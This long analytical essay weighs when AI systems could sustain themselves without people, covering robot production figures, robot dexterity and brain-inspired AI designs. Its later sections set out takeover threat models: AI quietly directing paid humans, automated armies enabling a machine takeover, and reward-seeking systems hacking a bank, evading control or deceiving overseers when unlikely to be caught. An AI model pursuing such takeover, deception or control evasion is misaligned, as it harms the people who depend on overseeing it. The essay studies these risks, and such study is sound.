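Cotra's (2026) test in *Self-sufficient AI* is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes what this would take. To keep running, the systems would have to use robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings housing their chips. They could make room for some extra copies by improving their code, but would eventually need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.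 In the long run, the systems would also have to replace materials that ran out, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The test depends on what people have deployed as well as on what machines could do. If people were still running the power stations and then stopped, AI systems capable of doing the work might not be able to build the necessary robots before the power failed.

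Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten, or by early 2036. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching earlier robots. Six years before the exchange, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that such machines seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need too much human maintenance for a business with thin margins. Self-driving taxis took years to go from handling 99 per cent of situations to handling nearly all of them. These are good reasons to expect delays, though the makers of AI chips have much more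 money to spend on automation than Starship does.

Lee also doubts that machines would have enough knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the equipment and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular pieces of equipment that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. The beginners in the biology laboratory mostly failed despite expert advice from language models, which is some evidence for Lee's view, but they had only eight weeks.

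Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from different assumptions about how fast AI itself will improve. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research without people, and within a few years will do it better without human help than with it. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to control robots, from far less data than today's systems need. If that speed-up does not happen, Cotra's estimate of ten years looks much too short.

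A very intelligent system might also do without familiar kinds of robots, so counting robots cannot settle how much it would depend on people. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI systems in a data centre could direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would be the equivalent of a cell that Lee said was missing. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent system would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". In Understanding AI, Lee answers that living things are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, so the designer would still have to run slow experiments that often fail. Experience with drug development supports him, but nobody has seen what a superintelligent system could do.

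### Whether bodies or control software hold robots back

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because of their control software, which was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. If a robot is still clumsy when a person controls it, the software is not the only problem.

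Robot races give some support to Cotra. In the 2025 Beijing half-marathon, only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) says that operators had to guide the robots throughout. The 2026 race was much faster. The winner, Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

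Lightning steered itself, as did about 40 per cent of the robots in 2026, and people controlled the rest remotely. Another Honor robot, under remote control, crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the scoring favoured robots that navigated alone. The remotely controlled robot was only about two minutes, or 4 per cent, faster than Lightning. On a prepared course, the software steers nearly as well as a person with a remote control. The robots' bodies have improved too, and Honor credits long legs and a liquid-cooling system. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier, so not every team had mastered a prepared course.

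Robots have made the same progress in sprinting. At robot games in Beijing in August, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). But Lee says that running and dancing are comparatively easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. A robot that repaired power stations would spend far more of its day handling objects carefully than running.

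### Brooks on hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made the most detailed case that robots remain far from human dexterity. His 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to do manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply within decades. A robot at MIT was stacking blocks in 1961, but the usual robot hand is still either a suction cup or a pair of flat fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

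Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope that robots will learn dexterity from videos of people at work, as language models learned from text. Brooks admits that the success of this kind of learning astonished him. But he argues that it worked for speech and images because engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. A video of someone buttoning a shirt shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or what they feel.

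Remote control does not supply the missing information either. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that an operator can do little more with a robot's fingers than open and close them, and gets no proper sense of touch or of the force at the wrist. From videos, Holson estimates that robots trained by remote control are precise to about one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, but not to clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand, one of fifteen tasks he proposes that any eight-year-old can do. Unlike in the half-marathon, putting a human mind in control does not make the robot skilful here, which supports Lee. However, the equipment connecting the operator to the hand causes some of the trouble, so the test is imperfect.

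Brooks discloses that his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoids for investors' money. His evidence about hands still stands, but manufacturers are working on the gap he describes. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese company AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands and now offers one with touch sensors over its whole surface. These are the company's claims, and sensors provide only the data from which a robot might learn. Other sensors would not have to imitate skin. Self-driving cars use radar and laser scanners to make up for the limits of their cameras, and a robot hand might also use other kinds of sensors to make up for a poor sense of touch.

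Brooks's conclusion is also narrower than the claim that machines will always need people. He argues against robots that can step into any human job without changes to the workplace, and he expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that look like neither people nor today's humanoids. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

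### How many robots there are and what they do

The market-research firm Counterpoint estimates that customers installed 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 (Mreža, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, 2026). Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). By the end of September the total had passed 38,000.

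Other counts differ. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year, citing the firm Smart Analytics Global, while a Chinese industry body quoted in World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) claims over 40,000 for China alone. The counts may differ partly because makers disagree about which robots to include. Unitree, which mostly sells robots with legs, objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots with a humanlike torso on wheels.

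Few of these robots do work that would keep a power station running. According to Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6 per cent went into entertainment, 27 per cent into research and data production, and 19 per cent into guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent and logistics 4.9 per cent. Many of the robots used for data make movements for other robots to learn from. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses accounted for over 70 per cent, but "commercial" may well include robots that greet customers in shops.

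ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) attributes most of the third quarter's growth in humanoid robot shipments to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and says that factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Some robots have steadier jobs, such as loading machines on production lines or working in pharmacies. According to the report, round-the-clock shop work exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss.

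Shipment figures do not show how long a robot works between repairs or who repairs it, the two facts that matter most for Lee's argument. A robot's performance in a 50-minute race is also weak evidence of how it would hold up over a ten-year working life. In *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), a generally enthusiastic report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, industry insiders caution that the robots' real value will come from long-term work in places such as factories and shopping malls.

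Lee said in the exchange that a rapid take-off in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments that triple in a year are at least the start of a take-off. But he also wanted to see falling costs and easier repairs, and a boom in robots used as theme-park guides is weak evidence of either.

### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

Lee expects the step from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Simple arithmetic shows what the lower number would require. If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, they must increase yearly production by a factor of

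100,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2,000,

which is about 11 doublings, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. The time this takes depends on the rate of growth:

| Growth in yearly production | Doublings a year | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global's forecast, 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 | 0.76 | 14 |
| One doubling a year | 1 | 11 |
| Counterpoint's growth from 2025 to 2026 | 1.6 | 7 |
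| Two doublings a year | 2 | 5.5 |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting figure. If the true number for 2026 were 100,000, manufacturers would need only one doubling fewer, but growth from a small base rarely continues for long at its early pace. Theme parks and research laboratories cannot absorb 100 million robots a year. To keep growing, manufacturers will have to sell robots that do ordinary work well enough to pay for themselves, and they will then face the problems of hands and repairs again. A fleet of 100 million robots that each broke down once a week would need 100 million repairs a week.

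No one knows whether 100 million robots would be enough, either. If useful robots existed now and production doubled every year, it would approach 100 million a year at about the end of Cotra's ten years, so manufacturing alone is not a strong reason to rule out her timeline. Lee's fifty years depend on the claim that useful robots are still a long way off.

### People as the machines' hands

An AI system could gain power without being self-sufficient by using people. Lee grants that an AI model could run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would not put up with it.

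The number of people matters because a small group is easier to bribe or coerce. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She thinks that with millions of robots doing most of the work, thousands of people might eventually be enough. If the present number were 30 million, machines would have to take over 99.99 per cent of the jobs to bring it down to 3,000. Taking over 99 per cent would still leave 300,000 people.

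Even that calculation probably underestimates how many people the machines would need, because they may take over 99 per cent of each job instead of 99 per cent of the jobs. Lee points out that the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. If a robot in a Chilean mine needs help for five minutes a day, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same person cannot also climb a telephone pole in Ohio. He therefore thinks thousands of people would be far too few.

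In his 2014 article, Lee argued that any plan to take over the world would require the cooperation of thousands of people, and that a computer would be no better at enlisting them than a human scientist. But people could do the work an AI system needs without joining its plan. A reader's comment on Understanding AI suggests that such a system could pay or persuade people "to be its hands". An electrician who repairs a data centre works for wages and doesn't ask what every program on its servers is for. If an AI system left jobs and wages much as they were, it could rely on millions of people who had never agreed to serve it.

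Those people could stop work if they found out, which is a real check on such a system's power. But many of them would have to act together, and by then they might depend on the same machines for food and medicine. When each side depends on the other, the side that can hold out longer has the advantage. At present that is clearly people, who lived without data centres until recently, but this may change if they let older ways of doing things disappear.

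### A robot economy built for profit

Companies seeking profit might make machines self-sufficient without the machines planning it. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If suppliers were slow, AI companies could take over the work. They already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply.

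No sector can yet run without people. Planned Obsolescence notes that if people stopped all farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce something unaided, however badly, and "supremacy" for the point when removing people would raise output. Chess has passed both stages, because a human partner now only slows the computer down. Cotra thinks that if AI production reached supremacy, armies would by then be entirely automated and machines could easily take over if they wanted to.

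Lee answers that full automation is often not the most profitable choice. A specialised robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as somebody brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. Once machines do 99 per cent of a job, the owner can expand the business and hire people for the rest. Lee also wonders whether labour limits chip production. The industry may instead lack experts whose knowledge is hard to write down, in which case replacing their hands would not help much.

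Profit is therefore a good reason to expect that fewer people will be needed to make each chip, but a weaker reason to expect that none will. Cotra's best reply is that general-purpose robots could do the odd jobs that are too small to justify a special machine, just as one language model now does many tasks that once needed separate programs. That would work if such robots became cheap and dexterous, so the argument again depends on the problem of robot hands that Brooks raises.

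If the dependence ends, people may not notice. No company would hand a factory over to machines that could barely run it, so nobody would see when machines first became able to. Cotra therefore wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, count how many people it still needs, and track that number as it falls. People could also preserve the dependence deliberately. One reader commenting on Understanding AI proposes a rule against controlling repair robots over the internet. Such a rule would make repairs more expensive, and it would be hardest to maintain in the most competitive industries, including chips and weapons.

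## Whether a brain-inspired design makes a robot more dangerous

Engineers who want more adaptable robots often copy something from the brain, because it is the only controller known to manage skilled hands, balance and unfamiliar problems all at once. Newspapers and universities call the results brain-inspired or neuromorphic. People use these words for at least five kinds of system, most of which copy nothing that would give a machine a motive, although the names make it easy to imagine that the machine must have something like a will.

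### Five things called brain-inspired

Artificial neural networks are by far the most common brain-inspired design. They consist of many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights. The idea came from a simplified model of nerve cells developed in the 1940s, and by 2026 nearly all the best-known AI systems use it, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the likeness to a brain is slight. *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on what to expect from future AI, describes large language models as statistical rather than biological. Calling neural networks brain-inspired is historically correct, but it is no guide to how dangerous they are.

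Other engineers copy the way nerve cells signal. An ordinary processor keeps memory and computation apart and has to move data between them. A neuromorphic chip spreads both across many small units, which send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, only when something happens. Intel's Loihi holds up to a million artificial neurons and runs on milliwatts instead of watts, according to Michigan Tech's *Research into Neuromorphic Robots*. In 2026, Hongyu An, who leads that research, is testing robots with brain-inspired processors in mazes of the kind that psychologists use for rats and mice. In one, the robot has to learn from sensory cues which arm of a T to take. In another, it has to use landmarks to find the one safe exit from a round platform. The researchers check whether its routes become faster and more direct with practice, but the university gives no success rates.

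A more ambitious plan is to copy how the brain learns and what motivates it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, calls this "brain-like AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can reason and act across many subjects, as adult humans can. Nobody has built one on this plan. In *What's the problem* (Byrnes, 2024), he says it would not need spiking neurons or special chips, because what matters is the algorithm. It could also use far more power than the brain and still be cheap to run. The brain uses about 20 watts. A server that used a thousand times as much, or 20 kilowatts, would cost $3 an hour to power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Byrnes notes is well below the minimum wage where he lives.

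Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a particular brain and simulating it cell by cell, so that the simulation behaved as the brain's owner would. In 2024 a collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, around 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also does not show how strongly each connection works or how it changes. Biologists have had the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still cannot reproduce all its behaviour in a computer. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposed a series of realistic simulations of simple organisms as part of a safety programme, which suggests that human emulation is still far off.

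Some laboratories wire living neurons to machines. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game *Pong*, meaning that their rallies grew longer with practice. The company has since sold researchers a desktop version of the system. The cells need warmth and nutrients and die within months, so a robot that relied on them would depend on people even more than one with an ordinary chip.

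### De Garis's billion neurons

Hugo de Garis, who predicted a war over whether to build artilects, spent the 1990s trying to build an artificial brain. His project in Kyoto aimed for a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The neurons would grow inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. He planned to evolve the brain instead of designing it. A program would generate many small networks at random, test each on some task, keep the best, vary them and test again.

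An American company built special hardware for the project, the CAM-Brain Machine, which could in principle run about 75 million neurons, or 7.5 per cent of the target. The neurons were to be divided among some 64,000 modules and control a robot kitten. De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001, the year of his deadline. He later held university posts in the United States and China but never completed the brain.

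Designing the whole brain was probably a bigger obstacle than the shortage of neurons. The machine was meant to evolve a single module in seconds, but the evolutionary process didn't cover the rest of the design. People had to decide what each of the 64,000 modules should do, devise a test for it, and connect the modules so that they could make a robot kitten walk.

Other engineers have since reached de Garis's number of neurons. In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips have up to a million artificial neurons each, about 1.15 billion in all. Researchers use the machine to study efficient computing, and nobody considers it as intelligent as a kitten, let alone an artilect.

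A neuron count is a poor measure of ability because it leaves out how the neurons are connected, what they have learned and how much each one does. An artificial neuron may be a single line of arithmetic, far simpler than the complex chemical system of a living neuron. The count can mislead even when comparing animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

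The number of neurons is a worse measure of a machine's danger than of its competence. At most, it hints at competence, which is only one part of the machine's means to do harm, and it doesn't measure motive or opportunity. A machine with no neurons can be competent, like Deep Blue, or dangerous, like the radar in Greenland that mistook the moon for a missile attack.

### What a brain-inspired chip changes

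An himself warns that his robots' behaviour may gradually drift away from the limits their makers set, because the robots keep learning after they leave the laboratory. A safety test therefore shows only how a robot behaved on the day of the test. Robots that learn separately will also come to differ from each other, which makes a single trick less likely to work on all of them but means that an inspector who has examined one can no longer vouch for the rest.

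According to Michigan Tech, his remedy is to make every decision traceable, so that people can monitor the robot and step in when it learns something unsafe. That may well be feasible for a robot in a maze. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it would work for a much more capable learner. Some of what such a system knew might be hard to put into words, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if an expert could decipher one item with careful study, millions more would remain, and they would keep changing. A company that paused its system to re-examine it would also fall behind a competitor that did not.

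Drift comes from continual learning, however, and an ordinary chip can run a program that keeps learning. The neuromorphic chip adds low power consumption and independence from a network. An recommends it for robots in space or disaster zones, where no data centre is within reach, and the same independence would suit a weapon that has lost its radio link. The power saving is easy to exaggerate. If a walking robot used 100 watts for its motors and 10 for its processor, cutting the processor's share to 0.1 watts would make the battery last about 10 per cent longer. That would slightly increase the robot's opportunity to do harm without affecting its motive.

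### Whether a partial copy is less safe

The serious dispute is about machines that copy the brain's design, because they might or might not copy human motives too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a partial copy may be less safe than a complete one. A complete emulation of a kind person should be kind too. Engineers who copied only some of the brain's methods might get the intelligence without the kindness. They might also succeed before they understood why those methods work, because they would be imitating something that already works.

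David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly replied in a 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. They argue that warnings against treating machines as if they were human make sense for a chess program, but not for a machine that reproduces the essential computations of human thought. What we know about people is the best available guide to how such a machine will behave. More hopefully, they add that a mind may need basic drives towards social interaction to develop its abilities at all. A child with no interest in other people would have trouble learning to talk. If that holds for machines, engineers will have to include social drives to get the intelligence, and can use the same drives as a basis for friendliness.

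The argument depends on whether social drives are "essential" to intelligence. If they are, the partial copy that Bostrom feared would be too stupid without them to be dangerous. If they are optional, engineers in a hurry may well leave them out.

### Byrnes's argument that engineers could copy the learning without the kindness

Byrnes thinks that they are optional. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), part of a long series of posts that he revised that year, divides the brain according to whether a region learns its contents or has them from the start. His argument runs as follows:

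1. More than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out producing useless signals and learns everything from experience.
2. The remainder, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits laid down by the genes. These supply innate drives, and reward the learning part when it satisfies them.
3. All motives come ultimately from those drives, including the wish to be kind or fair.
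4. A machine would need a few innate drives in order to become intelligent, but kindness is not one of them.
5. Engineers will therefore copy the learning part, add the few drives it needs, and write in others that suit their own purposes.
6. The result will be a capable machine whose motives are unlike any human's.

A squirrel's cortex and a person's probably learn in broadly similar ways, but squirrels become good at burying nuts and people become good at office politics. Byrnes thinks this is because their brainstems reward different things. In the same way, one learning program can master chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for playing well.

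Byrnes supports the claim that intelligence depends on the learning part by comparing species. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with that part, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. The pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that the region starts out empty.

Many scientists disagree with Byrnes. He lists Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists among his opponents, because they think that evolution built specialised knowledge into the cortex. O'Reilly, who wrote the 2017 paper with three others, agrees with Byrnes on this question. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher with similar ideas, calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis. If Pinker is right, engineers would have to copy more than a learning method, which would make the project harder. Copying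 the cortex's built-in contents would make the robot kinder only if they included motives as well as knowledge.

Byrnes argues that motives need a source. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program by DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start to pursue justice. He also cites experiments on rodents in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting, and he expects the same of humans. Finally, he argues that nobody can derive what ought to happen purely from what does happen, though he admits that not everyone accepts this.

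The claim that general intelligence doesn't require kindness is based mainly on examples of people who have little of it. Byrnes has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and language, could carry out elaborate plans, and could answer questions about ethics correctly, but weren't moved by the answers. People with autism or schizophrenia, and a well-known patient without an amygdala, also have general intelligence, though their social drives differ from other people's and from each other's.

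The evidence from sociopaths is weaker than it looks. Byrnes grants that they have some social instincts, since they take more interest in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. They also grew up among people who talked to them. They show that someone can be intelligent with unusual social drives, but not that a mind could develop without any. Byrnes partly allows for this, since he thinks a learning machine would need curiosity and probably also a drive to pay attention to human speech and activity. Otherwise it might look for patterns in clouds forever. But a drive to pay attention is much easier to build than affection. A program that can tell whether a sound is speech would be enough to reward a machine for listening, and such programs already exist. A con man also pays close attention to people, so the social interest that a mind may need in order to learn is not the same as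 goodwill. Byrnes therefore has a stronger argument than the 2017 paper on this point.

His forecast of what engineers will do is more open to question. He says that a machine-learning researcher building a system to make money would reward it for a higher bank balance, and the system would do well until it became clever enough to hack the bank. Nobody knows how to write kindness as code, and engineers do not need it to get impressive results. But companies have sold chatbots to hundreds of millions of people and know that customers will not put up with a callous one, so they will at least try to make a brainlike machine agreeable.

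Byrnes expects them to try and fail. He thinks language models mostly follow instructions sensibly because they learned by imitating what people wrote, whereas a brainlike machine would learn by pursuing rewards. If so, a system that resembles the brain more closely would be harder to control than the models of 2026. Engineers could presumably train a brainlike machine on human writing too, but nobody knows how much of the sensible behaviour it would learn, because no such machine exists. Byrnes estimates that one is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could take more or less time.

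A machine with nonhuman motives can be harmless, for example if it wants only to finish today's crossword. Byrnes argues that nonhuman motives can lead to danger through instrumental convergence, which he accepts is not inevitable. It applies to machines that care about how the world will be weeks or months ahead, because only they have time to benefit from gathering resources or evading control. He thinks companies will build such machines because the others would accomplish very little.

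### Hawkins's reassurance and Herd's retreat

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, divides the brain in much the same way but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the cortex learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own, and that people's dangerous urges come from older parts of the brain, which he does not plan to copy. In Byrnes's paraphrase, a cortex by itself is as harmless as a map lying on a table. Byrnes finds that reasonable but beside the point, because nobody plans to build one alone. Anyone who wants a cortex to do something must connect it to a source of motives, and the safety of the whole system then depends on that source. Hawkins's argument is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings ambition with it, but it does not show that a finished robot would be safe.

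Seth Herd, who wrote the 2017 paper with three others, has since moved towards Byrnes's view. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (Herd, 2025), he writes that he still accepts much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he had only half endorsed as a compromise with his co-authors. In a comment below the post, he gives two reasons why he no longer thinks the approach is adequate. A humanlike machine probably won't have human social instincts, because they are difficult to reverse-engineer. And even if it had them, society would not constrain it in the same way as it does people, who behave well partly because of that constraint.

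Herd still reasons from human nature, but now mostly as a warning. Humans are competent, pursue goals, deceive each other and are sometimes very dangerous, so he thinks people would understand the risk better if they pictured a machine with those traits but without the instincts that restrain humans. Yet Herd, who spent about 23 years modelling the brain with neural networks, also writes in his online profile that building humanlike agents out of language models may be the best hope of survival, partly because they reason in English that people can read. He adds that this may be wishful thinking.

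### Conscious and hostile, or humane

The popular fear rests on two doubtful assumptions, that a machine with a brain would become conscious and that consciousness would make it turn on its makers. A chip that sends spikes is no more obviously conscious than one that doesn't, and Byrnes says his argument doesn't depend on whether a brainlike machine has experiences. The title of the 2022 paper on the *Pong*-playing neurons claimed that they "exhibit sentience", and a group of other scientists objected to the word. The case for consciousness is much stronger for an emulation of a whole human brain, though philosophers who share Bishop's or Searle's views would deny that even this was conscious.

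A conscious machine would still need a reason to be hostile, since consciousness alone doesn't make cows or infants hostile. If Byrnes is right about rodents, aggression comes from particular circuits, and engineers could leave them out. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes leaving out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight.

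The film plot makes sense in one case, the whole brain emulation of a human being. The emulation would have the human capacity for resentment, and if its owners made it work without rest or pay, they would be the first to do wrong, and it might reasonably want to be free. Čapek's scientist gave his robots pain and sensitivity before they rebelled, and an emulation would have both from the start. But whole brain emulation is the furthest from being built of all the designs called brain-inspired.

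The opposite inference is that a brainlike machine would be humane. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody could ever write human interests into a formula, and that engineers should instead build a machine that is brainlike throughout and raise it like a child in a caring home. But a loving home works on a child who already has the drives to respond to it, and a crocodile raised by the same parents would turn out differently. Byrnes also doubts that the effects of an upbringing would last. Adults who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits for ones that suit them better, and a machine that kept learning could do the same.

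Copying the social drives as well would help, and Byrnes has worked for years on how to do it. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike machines probably can too. But he sees several ways the copying could go wrong. People recognise their fellow creatures partly by faces, voices and touch, and a machine that counted different things as fellow creatures might care about teddy bears, or regard people much as people regard bacteria. A machine with only sympathy might keep everyone blissfully drugged. In humans, pride and the wish for approval discourage such schemes by making people respect what others want, not only how they feel.

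That wish for approval may not last if the machine is much more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A machine far cleverer than everyone around it might never expect to be caught. It might even get approval by altering the people who give it. Byrnes argues both sides and doesn't settle the question. In favour of optimism, he notes that people sometimes behave well to live up to an imaginary judge, such as a cartoon character, whom they cannot deceive. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

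History is less reassuring than that example. Herd points out that ordinary people with normal social instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide, out of self-interest, convenient false beliefs or fear of their neighbours. Human drives have led to tolerable behaviour mostly among people who were roughly equal in strength and could punish each other. A machine with a perfect copy of those drives, and far more power than anyone who might object, would be like an absolute ruler, and few people would choose to live under an absolute ruler just because he was human.
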